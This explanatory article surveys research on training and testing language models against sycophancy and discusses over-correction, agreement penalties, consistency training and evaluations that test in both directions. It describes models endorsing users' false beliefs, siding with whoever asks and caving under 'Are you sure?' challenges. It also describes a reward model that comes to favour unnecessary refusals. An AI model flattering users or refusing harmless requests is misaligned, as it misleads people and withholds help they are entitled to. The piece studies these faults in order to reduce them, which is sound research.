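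The 572 corrected labels made up only about 0.3% of the data but had a large effect. When Peng and colleagues left out this step, the smaller version's accuracy at preferring justified refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, but its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. So the corrections made the reward model better at favoring justified refusals but also made it favor some unnecessary ones. At Meta, by contrast, filtering examples that penalized justified refusals had barely helped. This may be because Meta's team removed examples, while Peng and colleagues corrected the labels.

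The check doesn't cover factual disputes, so the system could still record an accurate correction as an error if the user rejects it. If the model endorses antibiotics for a cold and the user asks which one works fastest, the system could also count the question as positive engagement. Peng and colleagues didn't measure how often their reward model favors endorsements of false beliefs, so the good results on factual questions only suggest that the problem may be limited.

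### When the correction goes too far

The main objection to penalizing agreement is that the model may start to contradict users who are right. Suppose a company can't tell which beliefs are false, so it penalizes all agreement. Suppose also that its model agrees 90% of the time with users who correctly doubt antibiotics. If nothing else in the reward favored either reply, training with a penalty of 0.1 and β = 10 would reduce that rate to 77%, and the larger penalty of 0.31 would reduce it to 29%.

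*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found over-correction in three small models. It tested them on 1,000 questions they had first answered wrongly, with the user then tentatively suggesting the right answer. After training on examples of disagreeing with mistaken users, the models accepted the suggestion only 27% to 47% of the time, compared with 61% to 75% when they were told to reason step by step without that training. The researchers avoided this with their own method, which rewards useful reasoning steps as well as correct answers. It made the models much less sycophantic and raised acceptance to between 65% and 80%.

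Newer models show a similar trade-off. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user or by a source described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer only 21% of the time, but it also adopted the trustworthy source's answer only 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Instructions against sycophancy made the models tested less responsive to both the user and the source, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87).

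These researchers think models defer to users partly because they tend to update on whatever the prompt contains. Consistent with this, telling models that only a private grader would see the answer barely changed how often they followed the user's false belief. If the researchers are right, removing the reward for pleasing users would leave some factual sycophancy in place, and suppressing the rest could make models less likely to learn from good evidence.

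Consistency training has the same side effect. It made the models that Gupta and colleagues tested less likely to follow correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, and in most cases the drop was larger for correct suggestions. This is probably because ignoring every suggestion is the easiest way to give the same answer with and without one. Making the training examples depend on whether the suggestion was correct mostly weakened the improvement.

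Some of this loss is acceptable. A user's bare guess is weak evidence, so it gives a model that can't answer the question little reason to agree, even if the guess happens to be right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad therefore use the evidence available at the time to judge whether a model should update. It is more worrying when a model rejects strong evidence, or denies something it would have affirmed if the user had said nothing.

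The side effects can also be smaller than the benefit. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) adjusted a small Llama model's activations to make it disagree more. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 20%. Agreement on matters of taste, where the model had tended to agree with whatever the user said, fell by 75% to 92%.

### Testing in both directions

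A test that uses only mistaken users can't detect over-correction, because a model that always disagrees would get a perfect score. A fuller set of tests would look like this:

| What the model receives | What it should do | Fault if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A question with no opinion | Answer correctly | Ignorance |
| The question and the user's right answer | Agree | Over-correction |
| The question and the user's wrong answer | Correct the user | Sycophancy |
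| "Are you sure?" after a right answer | Keep the answer | Sycophancy |
| "Are you sure?" after a wrong answer | Reconsider | Stubbornness |
| Strong evidence against its answer | Change the answer | Stubbornness |

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, shows how to combine the two "Are you sure?" tests. If *a* is the share of questions the model first answers correctly, *k* the share of right answers it then gives up and *c* the share of wrong answers it repairs, the challenge changes its accuracy by

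$$(1-a)\,c-a\,k.$$

Qwen3-4B, a small model, started at 66% accuracy. When challenged, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% would lose about 8 points. A company therefore can't judge a fix by the number of abandoned answers alone.

Lee also found that adjusting Qwen3-4B's activations could completely stop it from abandoning right answers, but its repair rate then fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. In that test, the model had to answer without reasoning first. In the main experiments, longer replies greatly increased the number of repairs but had little effect on the number of abandoned answers. Tests that force short replies may therefore make a model look less able to correct itself than it is.

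Training can also reward a model for both resisting pressure and responding to evidence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) pairs each question with two passages that support opposite answers and adds different levels of pressure from an authority. One part of the reward favors resisting the pressure. Another favors changing the answer when the passage changes, so a model that never changes its answer would fail that part.

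### Who decides what is true

Most of these methods need a judgement of truth that doesn't come from the rating. The agreement penalty applies only to false beliefs, so someone has to identify them. Accuracy checks and fault-finding also require knowing what is true. Matched prompts don't, but they only make answers consistent, so a model that told everyone antibiotics cure colds, whatever they believed, would pass the test.

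For some subjects, companies can check users' beliefs with questions that have known answers, tests that run a program, or annotators who consult references. These methods cover only part of what people ask about. A judge model could label many more beliefs, but even a fairly accurate one can cause over-correction when most users are right. Suppose users state 1,000 beliefs, 800 of them true, and the judge is right 95% of the time. It would flag 190 false beliefs and 40 true ones. If training penalized agreement with flagged beliefs, about one penalty in six would punish agreement with a user who was right. If 950 of the beliefs were true, that share would rise to half.

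The company could reduce this problem by applying the penalty only when the judge is very confident, or when several independent sources agree. It would then miss more false beliefs, particularly in specialized subjects. The company should also hide from the judge that the user believes the claim, since a sycophantic judge would otherwise label too many beliefs as true.

### Taste and values

On matters of taste, researchers can test whether a model agrees with opposite opinions. Buchan had a user tell the Llama model that cats are better than dogs and, in a separate conversation, that dogs are better than cats. The model usually agreed with both. It also agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it usually rejected the opposite claim, so that agreement seems to reflect a stable preference rather than sycophancy. *SWAY* (2026) applies the same principle, scoring models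 on whether they would still agree if the user had taken the opposite view.

A similar test works for personal conflicts. One benchmark that Yang and colleagues used takes disputes from Reddit and retells each from the other person's side. A model that says the writer did nothing wrong in both versions is probably siding with whoever is asking. The test doesn't show who was right, and in some disputes neither person did anything wrong.

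Stated preferences are often useful information, so a company can't require a model to give the same reply regardless of what the user says. Someone who likes quiet vacations should get different recommendations from someone who likes nightclubs. But if two people submit the same poem, the one who is proud of it shouldn't get a more favorable assessment.

Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that deciding where adaptation should stop is partly a choice about values, and that a company still has to make that choice even with a more transparent reward. For tone, length and format, the company mostly wants to know what users like, so ratings could reasonably count for more, provided it can separate a preference for a friendlier reply from a preference for one that agrees.
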